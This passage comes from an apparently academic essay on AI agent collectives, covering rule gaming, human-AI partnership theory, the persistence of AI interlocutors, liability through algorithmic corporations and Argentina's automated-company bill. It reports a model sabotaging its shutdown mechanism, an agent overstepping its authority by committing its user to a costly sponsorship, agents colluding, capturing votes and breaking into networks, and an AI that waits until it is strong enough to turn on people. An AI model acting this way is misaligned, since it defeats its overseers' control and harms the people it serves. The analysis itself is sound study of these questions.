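People also follow rules better when they make the rules themselves than when someone else imposes the same rules on them. Ruan and Zhang hope to find the same in agents, but they plan to compare rules enforced by smart contracts with rules written in prompts. If agents comply more with the contracts, enforcement alone could explain it. They would learn more by comparing agents that wrote their own rules with agents that were given those same rules.

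### Gaming and capture

When a rule is public, agents can work out exactly how far they can go. The market institution reduces a firm's fines only after concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, falls to 0.65 or less. Two firms that split a product 77% to 23% would meet this requirement. In the example above, real competition would give a split of about 64% to 36%, so the firms could keep much of their advantage. The Oracle might still detect them by their specialisation, but that sign also has a threshold.

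Penalties that expire create another loophole. If a warning has no consequences and lapses after a few rounds, a firm can collude, wait and collude again. Pierucci and colleagues recommend searching a graph for such cycles before relying on it. Designers could also keep the thresholds secret, but then the agents' owners couldn't check whether a penalty was fair.

*Capture* is more serious because those who are supposed to obey the rules gain control of them. In AgentCity, a group of agents could vote as a bloc. Ruan and Zhang plan to test their detector on five agents that submit identical rankings, which is the easiest case to detect. They acknowledge that a smaller group, or one that cooperates only on important votes, might never be caught. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that with three or more possible outcomes, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating its preferences under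 any deterministic voting rule other than dictatorship. Ruan and Zhang therefore aim to make manipulation harder and don't claim to prevent it.

The design also assumes that four clerk agents are trustworthy. These agents register members, run debates, supply evidence and draft contracts. The clerk that presents the evidence before each debate would be an obvious target. If most of the working agents are hostile and the human panel is compromised, the system has no defence left.

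Forbidding agents to change the constitution limits what they can capture but leaves power with the people who write it. A company could choose thresholds that its own agents easily pass. Ostrom's fishers had a good chance of noticing a biased monitor, because they used the same waters and lost fish when others cheated. Customers who overpay when two agents divide a market may never see the log, and neither design gives them a vote.

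## AI as a partner: groups of people and agents acting together

A partnership requires its members to try to achieve something together and to count on each other to keep at it, whereas an institution can work even if its members obey only to avoid penalties. Schmidt and Loidolt point out in *Interacting with Machines* (2023) that people expect a partner to share some of their goals, keep agreements and be able to do its part.

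Schmidt and Loidolt distinguish four ways for people and machines to interact:

- *Coordination*: each has its own goal and takes the other into account, like a pedestrian and a delivery robot on the same pavement.
- *Collaboration*: they share a goal that the person set, and people have programmed everything the machine might do, as with a robot arm that holds a part while a worker welds it.
- *Cooperation*: they share a goal that the person set, but the machine may pursue it in ways nobody anticipated.
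- *Social partnership*: the parties are broadly on a par, like two people who start a business.

They count collaboration and cooperation as weak forms of partnership and only social partnership as the strong form. Autonomy alone doesn't make a machine a partner. For example, the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* become autonomous and then overthrow the people who made them.

### A week with four agents

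Suppose Ines, who studies education, wants to know whether free school breakfasts improve attendance. On Monday she gives the question to a lead agent, which promises a draft by Friday and starts three more agents: one to find studies, one to extract their results and one to check the numbers. On Wednesday Ines notices that many of the studies measured only test scores, and tells the lead agent to drop those studies. On Thursday the extracting agent runs out of context, and a new instance continues from its notes.

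The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together by the way people plan. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston can leave the ride from the airport for later, but has to arrange it in time and can't also buy a ticket to Paris for the same day. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives five conditions under which two such planners share an intention to travel to Boston. Ines and her agents meet some of them better than others:

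| Condition | Two travellers | Ines and her agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Each intends that both of them get to Boston | Ines does. The lead agent pursues the review, but it's disputed whether it intends that the two of them write it |
| Their intentions interlock | Neither plans to get the other there in the boot of a car | Partly. The lead agent relies on Ines to set the question, but the checking agent may not know she exists |
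| Their plans mesh and they respond to each other | One helps with the other's luggage | Mostly. The agents drop the test-score studies when she asks |
| Each will continue if, and only if, the other does | Neither would go alone | Weakly. If Ines loses interest without telling the agents, they keep working |
| All this is out in the open | Each can tell what the other intends | Partly. Ines can read the logs, but an agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide |

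Responding to each other isn't enough by itself. Strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another without walking together.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses Bratman's conditions to argue that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of cooperation. The agents adjust to feedback and break a goal into steps, so users trust them as they would a competent colleague and check their work less. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman and the agent had the same goal, but their plans did not mesh, because the agent never asked whether he would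 accept the expense.

Yao also makes the stronger, less well-supported claim that current AI systems don't form intentions about what "we" will do. The work Yao cites dates from 2004, long before language models, and Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, not necessary. He allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function, and that a person's intentions about a partner may be only a set of dispositions to notice and help. The table therefore can't prove that Ines and the lead agent are not acting together. It is more useful for finding problems in their week, such as the agents' tendency to carry on with work that nobody wants any more.

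### What partners owe each other

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that an account of acting together must also explain what the parties owe each other. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) starts with Marta and José walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta, unlike a bystander, is in a position to rebuke him and demand that he keep going. If he announces that he's going home, she may well feel that he should have asked her first.

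Gilbert explains both reactions with *joint commitment*. Each party openly expresses readiness to be committed to a goal, both know this, and from then on they ought to act as a single body pursuing that goal would. Because they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone and each can hold the other to it. The resulting obligation isn't moral, so two burglars can owe each other their parts in a burglary even though they shouldn't carry it out.

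Gilbert thinks people act together only if they have obligations to one another. Bratman agrees that partners often have such obligations, but thinks they can act together without any. Four admirers of Ayn Rand could insist that they owe one another nothing and still play a string quartet, adjusting to one another because each intends that they play it together. On Bratman's view, Ines can work with the lead agent whether or not it owes her a draft.

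Whether the agent could hold Ines to a commitment is a harder test than whether she can demand her draft on Friday, since people also make demands of printers. If she said she would send the agent a dataset by Tuesday and forgot, an agent that reminded her would be making roughly the kind of demand Gilbert describes, and the review would be better for it. Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that we have reason to ascribe entitlements of this kind even to robots that feel nothing, if we collaborate with them.

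If Ines abandons the review on Wednesday, though, hardly anyone would think she needed the agents' consent. Gilbert's theory can accommodate this because partners can settle the terms of leaving in advance. In another of her examples, Patty meets Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. Ines's arrangement is closer to hiring someone than to walking with them, because she may leave at will and the agents may not.

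Joint commitment also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Gilbert allows that Marta and José can have the collective goal of getting to the bank even if Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway there and José secretly plans to complain about his knee. An AI agent could likewise take on the goal of finding a customer the cheapest flight even though its training has biased it towards one airline.

### Which entity is the partner?

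The lead agent promised Ines a draft by Friday, but it isn't obvious who or what made the promise. The instance that wrote the words may end on Wednesday. The model will still be there on Friday, but thousands of other people use it too, and its weights don't record what Ines was told. The team includes a checking agent that was never told about the deadline. The company that runs the service will probably exist for years, but its staff don't know that Ines is reviewing school breakfasts.

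In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues for another candidate, a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, which need not stay on any particular machine. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers the search for the entity's physical location interesting but a dead end. The search matters more to someone who is owed a draft, because some candidates last longer than others.

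The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting party on the AI's side of a conversation. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia. He calls the impression that somebody is present throughout the "persisting interlocutor illusion", and compares the situation to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time. The new doctor is a different person even with a full transcript of the last appointment.

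*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that an online shopping cart also runs on many machines, yet it persists and people can use it reliably. It adds that Birch's comparison understates the continuity, because successive instances share their weights as well as the conversation, as if each new doctor had the previous one's brain and memories. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's view, such psychological connections are what matters in survival, whatever produces them.

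Ines doesn't need to settle this. If a doctor promises a referral and writes it in the notes, whoever is on duty the next day can arrange it. The promise belongs to the post, like a retired judge's unfinished cases, and the clinic is accountable for it. Attaching the promise to the post also works in cases that are awkward for Chalmers's threads. The instance that took over on Thursday had notes but not the original conversation, and if someone had started two instances from the same saved point, each would have inherited the promise.

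A conversation may continue smoothly even if the same party is no longer there. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments on persistent agents that had an assigned character, or persona, stored in their files. Some of them resumed a conversation in an apparently appropriate way, but when asked whom the user was talking to, they identified themselves as the underlying model, "Claude, an AI assistant". The experiments covered one family of models and one set-up, so the problem may not be widespread. But if Ines had made an agreement with a persona, she couldn't tell from the tone of the next reply whether that persona's commitments still guided the agent.

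Gilbert treats incapacity as a special case. Someone who can't go on doesn't need permission to stop, but normally says so. An instance that runs out of context may end without telling anyone, so the software around it has to keep a list of open promises, pass it to the next instance and notify Ines of the change.

Replacing the model is more disruptive, because notes often record what people agreed but not why. Suppose Ines and the lead agent decided to leave out schools with fewer than 50 pupils, because a few absences there change the attendance rate a lot. A new model that saw only the rule might exclude a study that had already corrected for this. Ines would be wise to go over the plan again with the new model, as she would with a new colleague. Evans and colleagues argue that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill a role. That is true of the checking agent, whose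 job is easy to specify, but less true of a lead agent that Ines chose for its judgment.

The company can't take over the promise to finish the review, but it can make promises that no instance could keep, such as giving notice before it withdraws a model. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that it is hard to identify which agent is responsible for an outcome when a process uses several agents and developers keep updating or replacing them. A practical arrangement is to assign responsibility for the work to the role, whichever instance fills it, and hold the company responsible for the service.

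### When people and AI do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though better than people alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to underperform it when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's agents, but a simple calculation shows why the pattern could persist.

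Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about scans. Both are right on 74 and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 22, where the AI is right on 16 and the doctor on 6. The AI alone therefore gets 90 right and the doctor alone gets 80. If the doctor has the final say and picks a side at random whenever they disagree, the pair gets 74 + 11 = 85 on average, which is better than the doctor alone and worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the doctor must pick the right side in at least 17 of the 22 disagreements. With perfect picks, the pair would get 96.

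Combining human and AI answers therefore helps when people can tell which to trust. This is easier if they have information the AI lacks, such as that the patient moved during the scan, and harder if the AI makes them doubt themselves. Chai and Railton cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people deferred to an AI even when they had evidence against its advice.

It also helps when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, provided someone checks it. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They went on defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed, although they could have looked them up. Liu suggests designing the handoff from agents to people by deciding in advance what evidence must come with the work, what uncertainty the agents must disclose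 and which judgments a person must make. Ines might require a page number for every figure in her review and decide herself which studies to exclude.

Two experiments reported in 2025 tested people on their usual kind of work. At Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had staff develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The experiment didn't test AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the people improved on what the AI could do by itself. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, yet believed it had saved them time. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may be out of date. The programmers' mistake is still a good reason to measure how well a team of people and AI works instead of relying on its members'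 impressions.

*Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) draws on studies of peer support and of advance care planning, in which people set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Participants worried less about technical accuracy than about whether the AI would represent their decisions properly, blur who was responsible or displace human contact. For example, if an AI helps a man put his wishes into words, his daughter may later wonder which of the words were his, and a test that scored only the document's clarity would miss this problem.

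People also have to see an AI as pursuing goals before they experience it as a teammate, according to *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). Designers can use this finding to make a system feel like a partner, but it doesn't establish whether users should trust the system. One that feels more like a teammate than is warranted could easily make the doctor's 22 decisions worse.

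### Partners for a community

An agent can serve its user well and still harm the user's neighbours, for example by booking every free slot at the local clinic in case one is convenient. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green propose AI that answers to a community instead. They call each system a *kami*, after the Shinto spirits that watch over a particular place, and their project's site, Civic AI, describes it as "a bounded local steward, not a universal governor". A community should be able to own it, inspect it, correct it and switch it off.

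The proposal draws on care ethics, which starts from what people need and from how they respond to the help they get. Suppose a town wants a steward to share out water during a dry summer. Under the arrangements that Civic AI outlines, it might work like this:

1. The steward's operator signs a contract with deadlines and puts money in escrow, so that a broken promise has a cost.
2. Residents write the tests the steward must pass, for example that it never cuts off a farm without two days' notice.
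3. An automatic circuit breaker stops the steward if something goes wrong.
4. A farmer who challenges an allocation receives a clear public explanation.
5. When the drought ends, the steward shuts down, and the town can take its data to another supplier.

This deals with some of the difficulties in Ines's week. The promises are in a contract, so they don't depend on any one instance, and the operator has money to lose. The willingness to shut down also fits Bratman's fourth condition, that a partner should continue only if the other party does. A steward that stops when the town withdraws its support comes closer to this than agents that keep working for someone who has lost interest.

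Tang (2026) compares the present course of AI to a single crop, which one blight can destroy, and the alternative to many tended gardens. But towns that all run their stewards on the same model still face the single-crop risk, because every steward shares that model's errors, as hospitals do when they all use the same prescription checker.

Local control also depends on who counts as local. People downstream may need the same water, and a steward that faithfully serves the town could leave them with less. Even within the town, large landowners might have the most time to write tests. The project plans for cooperation between communities, but somebody still has to decide disputes that the towns' stewards can't settle.

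Small stewards would also have to compete with large companies. Civic AI proposes laws that let users leave a platform without losing their contacts, as Utah's Digital Choice Act aims to do. It also proposes rules requiring governments to buy only AI that outsiders can audit and that works with other systems. Even a well-run town steward would therefore depend partly on national policy to succeed. The proposal so far offers principles and mechanisms. Showing whether the stewards share out water better than a council with ordinary software would require comparing similar towns.

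### Whether "partner" is the right word

Schmidt and Loidolt warn that calling a machine a partner can imply that it has features it lacks. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025) argues that AI can collaborate effectively but not authentically, because it can't share mental states or take part in the mutual recognition between conscious beings that human partnership depends on. A user who hears "partner" may expect loyalty and tell the system things they wouldn't enter in a form.

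The word "partner" can also draw attention away from the company that controls the AI. Chai and Railton describe a release of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew after a change intended to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic and less useful. If a human colleague suddenly began to flatter everyone, people would look for the cause in that person. Users who thought of ChatGPT as a partner might have looked for the cause in ChatGPT, rather than in OpenAI's decision to change it.

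One reply is that cooperation doesn't require feelings. Bratman's quartet can play without affection or even a sense of obligation. Chai and Railton point out that we already hold corporations to norms against deception and broken agreements, although a corporation has no unified mind and no moral emotions. For these norms to apply, it only needs to be able to pursue goals, follow or break rules, and gain or lose by doing so. They also want AI agents to bring some critical perspective to joint tasks, which the word "tool" doesn't suggest. For example, Ines is better off with an agent that tells her the question is badly framed than with one that just answers it.

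This is a good answer to the claim that only conscious beings can cooperate. It is a weaker answer to the worry about loyalty. People rely on corporations partly because courts can make them pay, but the lead agent has no money and may not exist next week. If it fails Ines, she has to turn to the company or bear the loss herself. Schmidt and Loidolt's narrower term, "cooperation", describes her week quite well, because she set the goal, the agents pursued it in ways she hadn't foreseen, and the term doesn't imply that they would be loyal to her.

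## Who answers for a collective: legal identity, liability and moral standing

If the lead agent fails Ines, she knows which company to complain to. Blame is much harder to assign when agents built on several companies' models cause harm together without anyone telling them to.

### How many agents broke the law?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a user in 2030 who lets Claude fix a slow home internet connection. The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself, and some agents consult a service built on GPT-7. Small, cheap Qwen agents inspect the router and look for nearby access points, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa offers a 60% improvement and asks whether the user wants the technical details, which the user declines.

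After three months, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, because some AI agent entered default passwords. That is a felony under American law. Claude investigates and finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an outside mapping service, and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes. MeshBoost's agents supposedly only passed on what users sent them, the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises that build of Claude.

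The number of actors depends on what one counts. There were eighteen running copies of Claude, plus the mysterious one and all the other agents. Counting models instead of copies gives a handful. Counting by goals may give just one, if every agent was pursuing a faster connection. Arbel and colleagues favour counting by goals because they want courts to be able to deter whoever did it.

### Thin and thick identity

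They separate two tasks. *Thin identity* ties an AI's action to a responsible human. *Thick identity* marks off one AI actor from another.

Thin identity would be enough if one person had planned the break-in. Suppose a user tampered with a copy of GPT-7 and told it to hijack home networks by offering to improve them, and its Qwen helpers then trapped an innocent Claude. The police would need to trace the agents to that user, much as they can trace a bank transfer because banks must verify their customers' identities. Agents are harder to trace, since starting a new instance is far easier than stealing an identity. Even honest users have a motive to keep their agents anonymous, because they could be liable for an agent's mistake.

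In the original story, though, the user had no idea what the agents were doing, and a fine would do little to prevent the next break-in. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart should sometimes be liable, for example if a manager could easily have prevented it, but it would be absurd if courts could punish only Walmart. The employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to kill anyone. AI agents also make many decisions that nobody reviews, and people would lose most of the benefit of using them if they had to review every one. So there should be some way to penalize the agent itself for harmful choices.

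A penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. To show this, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose both are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to what Betty did, so a court can deter them only by punishing both. The court has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

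Copies of a model could resemble either pair. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when asked to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the evidence is weak because the models may just have responded to more dramatic wording.

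The answer also has practical consequences outside the courts. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly so that the models have less reason to resist shutdown. That promise wouldn't reassure an agent whose goals depend on one particular conversation.

### A company that AI agents run

To provide both kinds of identity, Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It would be a legal person, like an ordinary company. With an A-corp in charge, the work on the home network might go like this:

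1. The user registers the company, and a public register lists its number and records who owns it.
2. The user gives the company's private digital key to a Claude agent, which becomes its manager. Whoever holds this key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
3. The manager issues weaker keys, called tokens, to other agents. One copy of Claude may inspect the network settings but not change them, another may spend up to $100, and the Qwen agents may look at nearby routers and take notes.
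4. Every agent presents a certificate when it acts for the company. A bank or shop checks it against the register within a fraction of a second, and an order for $150 from the agent with the $100 limit fails.
5. Each act leaves a signed record, which an investigator can follow from the token to the manager, the company and the owner.
6. If the company harms someone, it pays from its own assets.

A court treats the company as the only actor, so nobody has to decide whether the copies of Claude are one agent or many. An ordinary employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting outside the job, but an A-corp could not use that defense for one of its agents.

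The owner would normally lose no more than the money in the company. Courts could demand more if the owner gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these exceptions readily and are open to abolishing the limit on liability if it causes trouble.

Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 could earn $10,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, ten times the gain. But the company can't pay much more than its $50,000, so it expects to lose only about $5,000 and has a reason to take the shortcut. The threat of a lawsuit would outweigh the gain only if the company had more than about $100,000.

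More awkwardly, the scheme might not solve the case that opens the paper. An agent that enters a default password on a stranger's router isn't making a contract, so nobody checks its certificate and it has no reason to present one. For Arbel and colleagues, an act without the certificate isn't legally the company's act. The records would show who ordered the work on the network and who paid MeshBoost, but perhaps not who broke in. Records of who paid for the computers the intruder ran on might be more useful.

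They accept that voluntary registration won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had no chance to check whether it was registered, and a money launderer would prefer an unregistered agent. They would therefore eventually require AI agents to register before acting in public, and require businesses to verify the agents they deal with. Unregistered agents would then find it harder to operate, because they would struggle to buy computing power, but those intent on crime still wouldn't register.

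### Whether the company would act as one agent

Registration alone provides thin identity. The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would also organise themselves into coherent agents, without anyone having to work out what their members want.

The argument is that an AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and would hold them through an A-corp. Suppose the agent that holds a company's master key is trying to book a flight to Istanbul, and another agent, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. If the first agent hands over the key, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight. So the first might let it look up cars to the airport, and give it more authority only as they come to trust each other. If every agent that controls access does this, the agents with the most power in a company will tend to share the company's goals.

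Managers will make mistakes, but Arbel and colleagues expect the companies that survive in the long run to be those whose powerful agents share the same goals, because a company whose agents work against one another wastes money and runs out of computing power. A company with shared goals would avoid breaking the law even if obeying the law were not itself a goal of any of its agents, because paying damages would leave it less money to pursue its goals.

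The weakest premise is that the manager cares what happens to the company's property in the future. An agent that books one flight will probably have finished long before anyone sues, so a judgment that bankrupts the company next year won't affect the agent. The argument works better for an agent that runs a warehouse for years, but even then the owner can pay out the company's assets as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues admit this in a footnote and suggest that a sensible owner would let a good manager spend some of the assets on its own goals, but many owners would presumably prefer a manager that didn't expect this.

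Selection can work even if managers don't care, but it favours companies that make money, and a well-organised fraud makes money as long as victims seldom catch it. A company could therefore become perfectly coherent without becoming law-abiding. Selection also works by letting bad companies fail, and their victims bear some of the losses from those failures.

Researchers could check the claim with the causal test of collective agency. They might fine a company for one kind of harm, then see whether its agents change their behaviour as a single agent with the company's goals would. So far, Arbel and colleagues have offered an online simulation in which language models adjust to changes in legal penalties. This suggests that models respond to penalties, but it doesn't show that a company's agents would come to act as one.

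### Anthropomorphism, treachery and power

Penalties work on people partly because people feel fear and pain, but Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps don't depend on software being like humans in this way. When they write that an agent wants something, they mean only that it behaves in ways that tend to bring that thing about. This is a good argument, and the experiment with two simulated firms supports it, since fines reduced collusion between language models that presumably felt nothing.

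A second worry is that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues argue that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and seize what a registered company owns. An agent that can pursue its goals lawfully also has less to gain from rebelling, and other A-corps that profit from orderly trade would have a reason to stop one that did. These arguments are persuasive as long as the courts are stronger than the company. But an AI that planned to turn on people would wait until the company was stronger, and by then it would have had years to grow legally. The other A-corps may not do much to stop it if most of them run on the same model.

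The last objection is that successful A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere, and might otherwise go to the few companies that build AI. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also keep them out of critical sectors, or limit their size until they had a good record. These measures depend on voters and legislators staying in control. Ordinary corporations already lobby against taxes and limits, and a few very rich people who own A-corps might do the same.

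### Three ways to decide who pays

The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner take a different approach in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They would not put every AI system into one legal form. Instead, who pays would depend on how the harm came about:

| What caused the harm | Who pays | In the home-network story |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous program made a wrongful decision | Whoever used the program, as an employer pays for an employee | The user, if the logs show that their Claude agent chose the contractor's network |
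| A *hybrid* of people and programs, whose contributions nobody can separate | The enterprise behind the hybrid, with the cost shared among those who control it and profit from it | MeshBoost's business, if its staff and its agents produced the bad map together |
| A crowd of interconnected programs, in which nobody can find the one responsible | A fund that the industry pays into | The makers and operators of such agents in general |

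In the first regime, the program gets just enough legal status for a court to ask whether its decision was wrongful. It doesn't own anything, so unlike an A-corp, it can't pay. If the user's own agent went wrong, the user might have to pay even if they weren't careless, as employers often must for their employees' wrongs.

The third regime would compensate the contractor even when nobody can identify the intruder, a case the A-corp can't handle. But a fund does little to deter anyone. If 100 companies contribute equally and one releases a careless agent that does $1 million of damage, that company pays only $10,000. Charging companies with poor safety records more would help, but that again requires thin identity, because someone has to work out whose agents cause the damage.

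The regimes may also be hard to tell apart in practice. A court could treat the same break-in as one program's decision, a joint product or the work of a crowd, and each company would argue for the version that makes someone else liable. The user, for example, would argue that it was the work of a crowd.

### Companies without people

An A-corp must have human owners, but the American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing law may already allow companies with none. A person would set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, and then leave. The company could still own property and make contracts, but it would have no members, and the program would in effect run it. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement.

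Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies run by programs would be most useful to criminals, because nobody can send a program to prison and a company can register wherever the rules are loosest. LoPucki therefore wanted to ban them. Arbel and colleagues think the same legal form would help prevent crime if these companies had human owners and public records. They propose controlling access to large markets and computing power, so that a company registered in a looser jurisdiction would still have to follow the rules.

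### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026 the Argentine government sent Congress a bill that would let AI agents run companies. President Javier Milei defended it in the *Financial Times*, and within days the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues recount the exchange in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe.

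Under Article 14 of the government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), an automated company pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its charter and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. It must also pay from its own assets for any damage its systems cause.

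The company's members risk only the contributions they have promised, even if it owes taxes or wages. But under Article 3, a court can hold the members or controllers liable if someone uses the company to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that they intended harm. If crime becomes the company's main and continuing activity, a court can dissolve it and make its members and administrators pay its debts, except for members who prove their good faith. An owner who did not know what the agents were doing would still probably lose only their investment.

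Press accounts differ on what the bill requires of human administrators, whom Article 14 doesn't mention. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the version sent to the Senate would let AI agents make up the board of directors. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that more than thirty civil society groups complained that the bill would require only a nominal legal representative and no documented human supervision. Both accounts could be right, since a person can sign for a company without directing it. The groups wanted to delete Article 14 and rewrite Article 102, on the use of AI in companies, so that a human would have to authorise every significant act beforehand.

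Arbel and colleagues like the rule that the company pays, but on the CLS Blue Sky Blog they call the compulsory name "a label, not a leash". They object that the bill includes no registries, digital keys or disclosure of the real owners, so a victim may not be able to find out which company's agents did the damage. This is partly unfair, because the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional draft provides for a free public register of company charters, which name the members, and would make front men liable without limit. But a member can be another company, so the charter need not name a person, and nothing in Article 14 links an agent's act to the company it works for.

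Most of the criticism in Argentina concerned the lack of a responsible human. The judge Julián Benito Flores told senators that there must always be a person behind the algorithm who answers for it, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. The country's main industrial association asked the Senate to drop automated companies from the bill. Infobae reports that even Emiliano Kargieman, a technology entrepreneur who defended the idea, thought automated companies would need more regulation than ordinary ones, and that Sturzenegger himself called the plan an "experiment".

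iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that in August the government backed down and agreed that each automated company would need a responsible person. According to C5N, the promised change had not appeared in the text by September. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, combines automated companies with human responsibility and identification of the real owners.

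The government's bill had apparently not reached a vote by early December. According to Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying*, Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November, and the government sets the agenda for any extraordinary session.

Requiring a responsible person would provide thin identity, but it would do little to prevent harm unless that person could see what the agents were doing and stop them. Otherwise a company could pay someone a small fee to take the blame.

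### When a group can deserve blame

A court can make a company pay without anyone thinking the company did something morally wrong. Whether a group can deserve blame is a separate question, and List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions the group must meet. It must be an agent that can make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, it must have access to the information those judgments require, and it must control the choice in question.

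List and Pettit argue that some companies meet these conditions, and that blaming only individuals can leave part of the blame unassigned. They discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left port with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized off Belgium, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was sufficiently at fault. If a company arranges its work so that nobody has to check the doors, each person's failure may look small, and only the company's failure is in proportion to the harm.

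An A-corp with a manager, a record and a procedure for weighing harm to others might meet List's conditions. The collective that formed among OpenAI's test agents probably would not, because it had no unified way to make decisions. The home network is less clear, because nobody knows whether its agents could have recognised that they were doing something wrong, or whether any group of them controlled the choice.

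Some philosophers think that no company could deserve blame, whatever its procedures. Velasquez argues that a company acts only through people, who have minds and bodies of their own, so the blame belongs to whichever of them brought the harm about. Punishing the company also hurts shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with it. That is a good reason to be careful with fines, but it doesn't show that the company was blameless, just as the harm prison does to a criminal's children doesn't show that the criminal was blameless. Blaming a company also doesn't mean excusing its directors, since both can be at fault.

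In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä grant that a robot might one day have every ability that responsibility requires. But engineers would have designed its values, they argue, and we don't usually hold people responsible for acting on values that someone else secretly implanted in them. Parents and schools shape children's values too, but a child can question what they taught her, while a developer can train a model to have certain values and retrain it if it starts to question them. This problem is probably less serious the more room the developer leaves for the model to disagree.

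Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can be responsible unless they can be punished, and that punishment has to involve suffering. If so, fining an A-corp does not punish it, because it does not suffer. Arbel and colleagues could accept this, because they want to prevent harm and compensate victims, and a fine can help with both. Victims' families who wanted somebody to be sorry would still have to look to its owners and developers.

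### Rights without consciousness

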